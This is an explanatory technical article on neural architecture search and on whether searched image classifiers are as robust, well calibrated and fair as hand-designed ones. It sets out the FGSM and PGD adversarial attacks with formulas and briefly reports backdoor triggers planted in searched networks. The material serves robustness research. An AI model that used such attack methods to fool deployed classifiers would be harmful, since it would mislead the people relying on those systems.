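# Robustness, calibration and fairness of neural network architectures found by searching for accuracy

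## What does architecture search optimise, and what does accuracy leave out?

A neural network's architecture specifies which operations the network applies to an input and how those operations connect. Training then sets the weights, the numbers inside those operations, so that the network's predictions fit a set of labelled examples. For a long time, people designed architectures by hand. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates this by trying many designs and keeping those that score best on a chosen objective. In image classification, the objective is usually accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly.

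Besides accuracy, people who use a network found by architecture search tend to want it to cope with images degraded by noise or altered by an attacker. They also want its stated confidence to match how often it is right, and its performance to be about equal for different groups of people. A search that scores designs on accuracy alone measures none of these other properties.

### The space, the strategy and the score

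*HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of recent methods, describes any NAS method by its search space, its search strategy and how it estimates a candidate's performance.

The search space is the set of designs that the search may choose from. Researchers often keep it manageable by searching only for a cell, a small block of operations, and stacking copies of it to form the full network. A much-used example comes from Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*. Their cell has four nodes, with an edge from every earlier node to every later one, which makes six edges. A node holds a feature map (a grid of numbers computed from the image), and each edge carries one operation that transforms the feature map on its way to the next node, where the arriving results add up. The search picks each edge's operation from five:

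- a 3×3 convolution, which slides a small filter over the grid;
- a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the numbers at each position;
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each value by a local average;
- a skip connection, which passes the feature map on unchanged;
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge.

Five choices on each of six edges give 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, many of which are duplicates. For instance, if the only edge into the second node is deleted, the two edges that leave that node have nothing to transform, so all 25 ways of filling them produce the same network. Dong and Yang counted 12,751 distinct designs after removing duplicates due to skip connections, and only 6,466 after also removing those due to deleted edges.

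Everything outside the cell stays fixed: an opening convolution, three stages of five cells each, blocks between the stages that shrink the image, and a final classifier. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 designs with the same recipe on three image collections. The most important here is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. The results form a lookup table that lets researchers replay some kinds of search in seconds and, more usefully here, study the whole space instead of only the best designs. The best design in the table reaches 94.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 93.97% for ResNet, a standard hand-designed network.

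The search strategy decides which designs to try next. Random search picks them at random. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and makes small changes to the better ones, while reinforcement learning trains a controller that earns a reward when it proposes an accurate design. On the NAS-Bench-201 table, the choice of strategy makes little difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10. Over 500 runs with equal budgets, evolution found designs with a mean test accuracy of 93.92%, compared with 93.85% for reinforcement learning and 93.70% for random search. That space evidently contains many good designs with nearly equal accuracy, so a search has many to choose from, and they may differ in other respects.

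Scoring candidates takes most of the compute. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reports that two leading early searches took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days, a GPU day being one graphics processor running for a day. Most methods therefore replace full training with something that takes less compute, such as training each candidate briefly. Dong and Yang found a correlation of 0.90 between validation accuracy after a compact 12-epoch training run and final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). When they instead used the accuracy at epoch 12 of a 200-epoch run, the correlation was 0.74.

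Another option is a supernet, one large network whose parts share weights, so that the search can score many designs without training each from scratch. Dong and Yang compared designs' accuracy in the supernet with their accuracy when trained separately. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.90, depending on how they trained the supernet and how its normalisation layers computed averages. In practice, a search therefore optimises a sometimes poor estimate of accuracy.

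### DARTS: search by gradient descent

The method of Liu and his co-authors, Differentiable Architecture Search or DARTS, made search cheap enough for ordinary laboratories, and many later methods build on it. Its starting point is that a choice among five operations is all or nothing, so gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network's weights, cannot act on it. DARTS replaces the choice with a blend. During the search every edge applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up the results in proportions that the search can adjust:

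$$\text{blend}(x)=p_1\,f_1(x)+\dots+p_K\,f_K(x),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_K}}$$

Here $x$ is the feature map at the node where the edge starts, $f_1$ to $f_K$ are the $K$ candidate operations, $p_k$ is the share of operation $f_k$ in the blend, and $\alpha_k$ is the adjustable number that controls that share. The fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Each edge has its own set of adjustable numbers, so the NAS-Bench-201 cell would have 30, five for each of six edges. They start at zero, which gives every operation a share of 20%. If the number for the 3×3 convolution on one edge rises to 2 and the others stay at zero, the convolution's share grows to about 65% and the other four operations fall to about 9% each.

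The search now has two sets of numbers to fit, the architecture numbers $\alpha$ and the ordinary weights $w$, and DARTS fits them on different data:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far predictions fall from the correct labels. The goal is to find the architecture that has the lowest loss on a separate set of validation images after its weights have been chosen to minimise the loss on the training images. Keeping the two sets separate matters. When Liu and colleagues fitted both the weights and the architecture parameters on the combined training and validation images, the resulting cells had test errors of 4.16% and 3.56% in two variants, both worse than the 3.29% of random search. They suspected that the architecture had overfitted, meaning that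 it had adapted to chance features of the training images.

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a network to completion before every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS takes a single training step instead, and uses the gradient

$$\nabla_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w-\xi\,\nabla_{w}\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha),\;\alpha\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the size of that step. The procedure alternates between this update of $\alpha$ and an ordinary update of $w$. Setting $\xi$ to zero saves time and costs some accuracy: Liu and colleagues reported a test error of 3.00% on CIFAR-10 after 1.5 GPU days of search with $\xi=0$, and 2.76% after 4 GPU days with the fuller version.

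At the end of the search, the blend has to become a single network. In the simplest form, each edge keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha$. For image networks, Liu and colleagues kept the two strongest incoming operations at each node, excluding the operation that deletes the edge. They then discarded the search weights, stacked the cell into a deeper network and trained that network from scratch. The search therefore never evaluated the user's network in its final form.

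The approximations can fail badly. On the NAS-Bench-201 space, DARTS searches on CIFAR-10 ended with a cell that has skip connections on every edge and scores 54.30%, about 39 points below what random search finds. Dong and Yang suggested that the DARTS settings, chosen for a different search space, did not suit theirs. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which enlarged the benchmark, reports that DARTS still performed poorly on CIFAR-10 but did relatively well on the other two image collections, which the paper attributes to their having more search data.

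DARTS sets the architecture parameters $\alpha$ using only the validation loss. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) define the goal of architecture search in general as finding the model in the search space with the lowest expected loss on the given data, with no other term in the objective. Loss is not quite the same as accuracy, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises a confident mistake more than a hesitant one and so carries some information about confidence. In DARTS, though, that information is about the blended supernet, whose weights the designers discard.

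Pang and colleagues used the same recipe to train ten networks from NAS methods, one of them a random draw, and seven hand-designed networks. On CIFAR-10, the NAS networks reached between 96.7% and 97.2% accuracy and the hand-designed ones between 95.1% and 96.8%. On a harder task, classifying small ImageNet images into 60 classes, the ranges were 72.2–76.8% and 62.3–73.9%. The NAS networks were generally more accurate, but on CIFAR-10 the difference was mostly a fraction of a percentage point.

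### Architecture search in 2026

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still uses DARTS as the standard example of search as a two-level problem. The range of search strategies has widened, and the survey by Gambella and colleagues now lists diffusion models and large language models alongside evolution and gradient descent. Much current work also scores networks on memory use, energy use or the time needed for one prediction, as well as accuracy. Gambella and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough for deployed systems and that robustness should also be an objective. They observe that existing NAS methods have often treated robustness and efficiency separately.

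Using language models in architecture search changes the search space more than the score being optimised. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed menu of operations with a language model that reads research papers, extracts design ideas and sorts them by category. The model then rewrites the code of an existing network according to a sampled idea, and the system trains the new network and records its accuracy and how much computation it needs. The better networks become the parents of the next round. On the three image datasets of NAS-Bench-201, the method beat the previous best results by 0.84, 2.17 and 2.35 percentage points.

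Such a search can favour ideas that are already popular in the literature. Sakuma and colleagues found that when ideas for feature-extracting operations were gathered from an earlier system's sources, about 70% involved attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. Their method, FairNAD, counters this by sampling evenly across categories of idea. "Fair" in the name refers to this even sampling, not to demographic groups. The system still maximises accuracy, within limits on computation.

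### Robustness: attacks and corruptions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, builds one in a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel of image $x$ would raise the loss $L$ of a network with weights $\theta$ on the correct label $y$. The attack then shifts every pixel by the same amount, the perturbation limit ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels.

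Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small shifts matter because their effects add up across inputs. If a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by nearly 1. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

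FGSM is fast, and its designers made no attempt to find the best attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most ε. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Papers call both versions PGD, but results from the two are not interchangeable.

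Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, means little unless the attack and the value of ε are given. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of one defended network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy), 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each figure under attack is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may lower it. For that reason, many later studies use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including a self-adjusting form of PGD and a method that needs no gradients.

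The defence in that experiment was adversarial training. Standard training minimises the loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst images that an attacker could make from them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The trainer attacks each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered batch. The first practical version, by Goodfellow and colleagues, averaged the loss on ordinary images with the loss on FGSM images and cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger values of ε, networks trained against FGSM had no resistance to PGD, so they trained against PGD instead.

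PGD training lowered the wider CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about eight points, from 95.2% under standard training, and it multiplies computing time because it runs an attack on every batch. Small networks that could learn the task under standard training gave the same answer to every image under PGD training, while larger networks achieved lower adversarial loss. Since training and architecture both affect robustness, a comparison of architectures has to hold the training fixed to attribute a difference to the architecture.

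Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur or weather effects rather than by an attacker. The usual benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, producing 75 damaged versions of a test set. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ran these tests and several attacks on all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 designs, which makes their dataset the main source on how robustness varies across a whole search space.

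### Calibration and fairness

A classifier normally attaches a confidence to its answer, a number between 0 and 1. It is well calibrated if the number means what it appears to mean: of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence:

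$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For each bin $B_m$, the formula takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and weights it by the bin's share of all predictions. For example, a network might make 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. If it gets 48 of the 60 right, a share of 0.80, the gap is 0.10. If it gets 26 of the 40 right, a share of 0.65, the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

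The network in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. The ECE formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the two errors add up. Comparing average confidence (0.78) with overall accuracy (0.74) would show a gap of only 0.04. A weakness of ECE is that a network would score zero if it gave every answer here a confidence of 0.74, even though its confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

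A network's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling, a correction applied after training, divides the network's output scores by a single positive number fitted on held-out data. This changes the network's confidence but not its answers, because the highest score stays highest. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy and very different ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares architectures both with and without temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide trends between models.

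Training for accuracy can even make a network's confidence less reliable. In one training run on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% during a phase in which the network's probabilities got worse. They concluded that training had sacrificed the quality of the network's confidence for accuracy. Their networks date from 2017, so the finding may not apply to newer designs.

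In this literature, fairness concerns gaps in error between groups of people. Overall accuracy averages over these gaps, and face recognition studies measure them separately, with metrics such as rank disparity.

### Comparing designs on two scores

Whether accuracy brings the other properties with it is partly a question about rankings. Suppose a search space holds three designs, with these invented scores:

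| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 20% |
| B | 93% | 30% |
| C | 91% | 25% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the same designs, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on clean accuracy and B, C, A on robust accuracy. Kendall's version subtracts the number of pairs whose order is reversed from the number whose order is the same, then divides by the total number of pairs. Only B and C keep the same order, so the result is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. Spearman's version uses the differences between each design's two ranks and gives −0.5. The two versions are on different scales, so comparing correlations across papers requires checking which version each paper used.

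The same table illustrates Pareto dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B dominates C, so there is no reason to choose C on these two scores alone. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better on one score. Together they form the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design dominates. A search with two objectives can return the whole front for the user to choose from. A search for clean accuracy returns only A, the least robust of the three, so the user doesn't see that giving up one point of accuracy would have gained ten points of robustness.

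Correlations over a whole search space need to be interpreted carefully, because the aim of a search is to find only the best designs. Dong and Yang found that the agreement between accuracies on different image collections fell sharply when they looked only at the best designs. The order of these designs is also uncertain, because training the same design twice gives slightly different accuracies. Dong and colleagues ranked the top 20% of NAS-Bench-201 designs by accuracy, once using a single training run and once using the average of several. The Kendall correlations between the two rankings were only about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.77 on the three image collections. When two measurements of accuracy agree only this well among the leading designs, a modest correlation between accuracy and some other property is hard to interpret.

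When a search scores networks only on accuracy, its effect on robustness, calibration and fairness depends on how these properties correlate with accuracy at the top of the ranking. If the correlation is strong and positive, a search for accuracy also delivers the other properties. If it is weak, they depend on choices made without regard to them, such as the available operations, the training recipe, or a scoring shortcut that happens to favour one kind of design. If it is negative, improving the search makes them worse.

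## Are architectures found by search easier to fool than hand-designed ones?

With standard training, architectures found by search are often easier to fool than hand-designed ones, at least when the attack is short or the allowed change is small. At the usual limit of ε = 8/255, a strong attack makes both kinds of network misclassify almost every image, so their accuracy barely differs. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that compare the two kinds directly, and neither used adversarial training in its main comparison.

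### One attack step against ten

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's architecture can protect it from adversarial attacks without special training. They compared five hand-designed networks with networks found by five search methods. The hand-designed networks were two sizes of ResNet, two sizes of DenseNet (which links its layers by many skip connections) and VGG-16 (a plain stack of convolutions). The search methods were DARTS, its later variants P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, ProxylessNAS (also gradient-based) and NSGA-Net (which uses evolutionary search).

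The attacker knew each network's weights and could change every pixel by up to 8/255. PGD took ten steps of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the networks had these accuracies:

| Network | Design | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Harmonic robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | hand | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% | 38.53 |
| ResNet-50 | hand | 94.38% | 50.05% | 23.45% | 37.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | hand | 94.76% | 50.94% | 24.06% | 38.38 |
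| DenseNet-169 | hand | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% | 41.06 |
| VGG-16 | hand | 94.07% | 52.42% | 20.03% | 33.03 |
| DARTS | search | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% | 13.21 |
| P-DARTS | search | 97.12% | 58.67% | 9.31% | 16.99 |
| PC-DARTS | search | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% | 17.87 |
| NSGA-Net | search | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% | 19.92 |
| ProxylessNAS | search | 97.92% | 51.73% | 3.22% | 6.23 |

Every searched network beats every hand-designed one on clean images by at least two points. Four of the five searched networks also do better under FGSM. Under PGD, however, every hand-designed network beats every searched one. The weakest hand-designed network, VGG-16, has 20.03% accuracy, while the best searched one, NSGA-Net, has 11.10%. ProxylessNAS has the highest clean accuracy in the table and the lowest accuracy under PGD.

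Both attacks worked within the same limit, so NSGA-Net's 66% reflects FGSM's weakness more than the network's strength. Using FGSM as a quick test on these ten networks would have favoured mostly the wrong ones.

The last column is a score that Devaguptapu and colleagues introduced to combine clean accuracy $C$ and PGD accuracy $A$ in a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{HRS}=\frac{2\,C\,A}{C+A}$$

For DARTS, this gives 2 × 97.03 × 7.09 / (97.03 + 7.09) = 13.21. An ordinary average would give 52.06, which would hide how badly the network does under attack. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and is never more than twice that number. When PGD accuracy is as low as it is here, the score depends mostly on PGD accuracy.

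### Harder datasets

On CIFAR-100, the searched networks were also less accurate than the hand-designed ones under PGD (2.3–3.1% versus 4.3–7.4%) but more accurate under FGSM (24.9–34.9% versus 17.1–22.9%).

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the difference is less clear. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks are more robust there under every attack, but most of this apparent advantage comes from DenseNet. Their conclusion holds for the best network in each group. Under PGD, the hand-designed DenseNet-169 kept 10.46% accuracy and the searched ProxylessNAS kept 6.48%. But two other hand-designed networks, ResNet-18 (2.41%) and VGG-16 (1.55%), did worse than all six searched networks, which ranged from 2.94% to 6.48%. The median was 4.68% for the hand-designed group and about 4.2% for the searched group.

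These ImageNet figures also need caution because they are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. ResNet-18 kept 21.65% accuracy under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, compared with 2.41% under plain PGD, and every other network in the table shows a similar gap. This is odd because AutoPGD should be the stronger attack, and Devaguptapu and colleagues ran it with ten random restarts.

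The top-5 scoring may be the reason, because an attack that aims only to make the top answer wrong can leave the correct class in second place, and the image still counts as correct. Plain PGD had already found damaging changes to most of these images, so the AutoPGD figures do not show that a fifth of them are safe. The PGD figures remain valid as upper bounds.

The paper's transfer attack results are also hard to use. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters images to fool one network and then tries them on another, which usually works less well than attacking the target directly. On CIFAR-10, however, all ten networks had accuracies between 8% and 14%, where guessing would give 10%, and the choice of network used to make the images made almost no difference. ResNet-18 scored 9.59% on images made with ResNet-18 itself, well below its 24.27% under direct PGD. The hand-designed networks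 averaged about one point more than the searched ones, which is too little to support a conclusion.

The fourth dataset, Flowers-102, has 8,189 pictures of 102 similar-looking kinds of flower. VGG-16 had the highest accuracy under PGD, 27.59%, although it had been the weakest hand-designed network on each of the other three datasets. DARTS came second with 19.29%, just ahead of DenseNet-169. The other three searched networks scored only 2.7–9.5%, lower than any hand-designed one. The searched networks also lost their lead in clean accuracy, with a best result of 95.97% against 97.44% for the hand-designed networks. These changes in order suggest that a ranking from one dataset should not be applied to another without testing.

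### Network size and the EfficientNet exception

The most robust network in the ImageNet tests, EfficientNet-B4, was designed partly by search. Its designers used architecture search to find a small base network, then increased its depth, width and image size together to create a family of eight networks, B0 to B7. B4 kept 16.99% top-5 accuracy under PGD attack, 6.5 percentage points more than DenseNet-169. Using search evidently does not by itself make a network easy to fool.

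Devaguptapu and colleagues used this family and four others to test whether larger networks are more robust. Within a family, networks with more parameters usually had higher PGD accuracy. ResNet's accuracy rose from 2.41% to 4.68% between 11.7 million and 25.6 million parameters, and DenseNet's from 6.93% to 10.46% between 8.0 million and 14.2 million. Size explains little of the difference between families, since the smaller DenseNet had higher PGD accuracy than the larger ResNet despite having less than a third as many parameters.

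EfficientNet's accuracy under PGD attack rose from 8.11% for B0 (5.3 million parameters) to 16.99% for B4 (19.3 million), with a dip at B1. It then fell to 9.4–11.7% for B5, B6 and B7 (30–66 million). The paper concludes that extra parameters improve robustness only up to about 20–25 million.

The evidence for that turning point comes from only three networks in a single family, because no other family in the comparison goes beyond 26 million parameters. Every EfficientNet was also tested on images of 224×224 pixels, although the larger variants are designed for larger images. Clean accuracy fell too, from 92.73% for B4 to 90.95% for B5. The mismatch in image size could therefore account for the decline.

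Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite trend in *RobustART*, a benchmark of robustness on ImageNet. They tested EfficientNets B0 to B4, increasing the image size with the network, and the larger networks were less robust to PGD. They suspect the image size is the cause, and larger inputs also went with lower robustness in networks they sampled from three supernets. This would fit the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that small changes add up across inputs, since a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change. When Tang and colleagues limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the larger EfficientNets were more robust, so even the direction of the size effect depends on how the attack is set up.

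### One training recipe for every network

Devaguptapu and colleagues compared networks that differed in training as well as design. They used published models where these existed and otherwise trained a network until it matched its published accuracy. NSGA-Net's designers, for example, had trained it with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. These differences in training could account for some of the difference in how well the networks withstood attack.

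Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their networks with the same 600-epoch recipe. All of their hand-designed networks were more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than any hand-designed network that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested. The exact versions of the networks may differ, but weaker training probably explains part of the accuracy gap in the table above.

For the main test, Pang and colleagues drew 1,000 test images at random from each dataset and ran the targeted form of PGD. They chose two target classes for each image:

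- the class that the network ranked second, which should be the easiest to reach;
- the class that it ranked last, which should be the hardest.

An attack counted as a success only if the network predicted the target class. The limit was again ε = 8/255, with steps of 2/255 and five random restarts.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks in over 90% of cases for the easiest target and over 75% for the hardest. For DARTS, the rates were 100% and 86.7%. The attack generally succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks. The released code's description on PyPI, a public index of Python software, gives an expected gap of about 10 percentage points, plus or minus 4. Searched networks also seemed more vulnerable on CIFAR-100 and on small ImageNet images, though on CIFAR-100 the results varied more from one searched network to another.

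The gap remained when the attacker had no access to the weights. Pang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with an attack that estimates the gradient by submitting images and measuring how the network's output changes. The searched networks were again easier to fool, especially for the hardest target.

They also counted how many networks each image could be made to fool, using the hardest target and a smaller limit of 4/255. More than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven of the searched networks, while fewer than 10 fooled seven hand-designed ones. Pang and colleagues infer that the searched networks share a weakness. The comparison is a little unfair because there were only seven hand-designed networks, so an image had to fool all of them. Those seven also come from quite different design traditions, whereas the searched networks all consist of repeated cells.

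Searched networks were also more vulnerable to most other kinds of attack. When Pang and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the searched networks lost 4 points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. Hidden triggers planted in the networks ("backdoors") worked almost every time on most searched networks for CIFAR-10. Searched networks were also easier to copy by querying them, and it was slightly easier to tell which images they had trained on.

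Several of these differences are small. The code description on PyPI gives an expected gap of about 2 points in backdoor success on CIFAR-10. For mislabelled data, it lists a smaller drop in accuracy for the searched networks, which contradicts the paper. The PGD result is better supported.

Even though every network was trained with the same recipe, that recipe may suit the searched networks better than the others, because 600 epochs is the standard schedule for DARTS networks on CIFAR-10. The attacks were also short, with at most three steps for the easiest target and seven for the hardest. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by no more than 6/255 from where the attack starts. The test therefore measures how quickly a network can be fooled, and a longer attack might have fooled the hand-designed networks too.

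A further experiment by Pang and colleagues suggests this. They dropped the target class, so that any wrong answer counted as a successful attack, and varied ε from about 3/255 to 12/255. The hand-designed networks were more robust throughout, but the gap shrank as ε grew because attack success rates for both groups approached 100%.

### What longer attacks leave

Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, attacked networks from two evolutionary searches, DENSER and NSGA-Net. For comparison they used WRN-28-10, a wide hand-designed ResNet. They downloaded all the networks ready-trained, so training recipes differed here too. Their multi-step attack is PGD without the random starting point. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies at ε = 8/255 for four of their six networks:

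| Network | FGSM | 10 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps, limit applied after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (hand) | 28.85% | 0.02% | 0.00% | no rescaling |
| DENSER | 16.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| NSGA-Net, searched blocks | 35.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.70% |
| NSGA-Net, searched cells | 55.06% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 12.70% |

Under FGSM, a single-step attack, the networks' accuracies differ widely, and NSGA-Net appears to be by far the most robust. A ten-step attack reduces the accuracy of all of them to practically zero. Under that stronger attack, the hand-designed network has no advantage over the searched ones, and none of them is reliable against a determined attacker.

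The last column may explain why Devaguptapu and colleagues found so much more accuracy left after ten steps. Many networks rescale an image before the first layer by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the typical spread. For NSGA-Net, this makes any change to the image about four times as large. If the attacker applies the limit of 8/255 after rescaling, the original image changes by only about 2/255. Valentim and colleagues ran the attacks both ways. With the limit applied after rescaling, the cell-based NSGA-Net kept 63.64% under FGSM and 12.70% after ten steps, compared with 66.08% and 11.10% for the NSGA-Net of Devaguptapu and colleagues with the same step size and number of steps.

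The match suggests, but does not prove, that Devaguptapu and colleagues applied the limit to rescaled images. If they did, their attack was about a quarter as strong as stated. Provided that all the networks rescale images in the same way, the comparison would still show that hand-designed networks resist very small changes better. This is consistent with Pang and colleagues' experiment, in which the gap narrows as ε grows.

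A more recent test supports the lower figures. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) trained the block-based NSGA-Net from scratch ten times and applied the limit to the original pixel values. The networks averaged 95.55% accuracy on clean images. Of the images they classified correctly, they still got 39.73% right under FGSM and 0.00% under 20 steps of PGD. Valentim et al. expect strong attacks to reduce the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to close to zero.

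When Valentim and colleagues capped the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares, at 0.5) instead of the change to each pixel, one searched network, DENSER, kept 18.10% accuracy under their strongest attack. All the others, including the hand-designed network, fell below 1%. The researchers could not say which feature of DENSER was responsible. Its accuracy was still falling as they added steps and restarts, from 30.76% after ten steps to 24.13% after fifty and 21.76% after a hundred, so a better attack might lower it further. DENSER had also been the weakest of the six networks against a single-step attack, which is another reason not to rank networks by such attacks.

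### How much comes from training

The training recipe can change robustness by as much as the gaps reported above. Tang and colleagues trained MobileNetV3, a compact network found by search, with two optimisers and kept everything else the same. Switching from plain stochastic gradient descent to AdamW raised its robustness to PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. For ResNet, the same switch mostly reduced robustness. There may be no recipe that suits all designs equally well, so a fair test might have to try several.

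Design still matters when training is the same. Tang and colleagues compared WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, two hand-designed networks of nearly equal size and clean accuracy. At a very small limit of ε = 0.5/255, WRN-101-2 withstood 36.6% of PGD attacks and RepVGG-B3 withstood 23.7%. This 13-point difference is somewhat larger than the typical gap between the searched and hand-designed groups that Pang and colleagues compared. Robustness may depend less on whether a person or a program chose the design than on the design itself. The ranking of networks can also change with ε. DeiT, a network built on attention, was more robust than the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255.

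Each side has so few networks that the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers include. Either leaving out DenseNet or adding EfficientNet to the searched group would reverse the ImageNet result of Devaguptapu and colleagues. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every distinct design in one search space.

Newer comparisons have not settled the question. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) reports that a searched network kept 84.9% accuracy when an attacker could change five pixels of each image, while some of the ResNets in the comparison fell to between 28% and 44%. But the searched network also used a mixture of rules for updating its weights, while most of the ResNets used a single rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learning rules.

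Results are less uniform after adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues applied it on CIFAR-10, DARTS and a few other searched networks became about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones, while others, such as DrNAS, were less accurate and less robust. Adversarial training also affected robustness much more than the choice of network did. In the 2026 experiments by Valentim and colleagues, it raised NSGA-Net's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0.00% to 50.75%, counting only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 84.89%.

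## Why might a search for accuracy select fragile architectures?

There are three main possible explanations for why searched networks fail sooner than hand-designed ones under short attacks. The search may score candidates too early in training, which would favour a kind of design that happens to be easy to attack. The search space may consist mostly of fragile designs, so any method would return one. Or many designs may tie on accuracy, in which case the robustness of the chosen one is a matter of chance.

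### Early scoring favours cells that train fast

Pang and colleagues begin their explanation with the shortcuts that searches use to score candidates. DARTS, for example, uses a single training step, and AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search, trains each candidate for only a few epochs. After so little training, a design that learns quickly scores better than a slower one that would end up just as accurate.

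Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, had already found signs of this preference. They measured the depth of popular searched cells (the number of connections on the longest path from input to output) and their width (roughly, how many inner nodes read directly from the cell's inputs). A DARTS-style cell with four inner nodes has a depth of at least 2 and a width of at most 4. The DARTS cell has a depth of 3 and a width of 3.5, and the other cells were also nearly as wide and shallow as possible.

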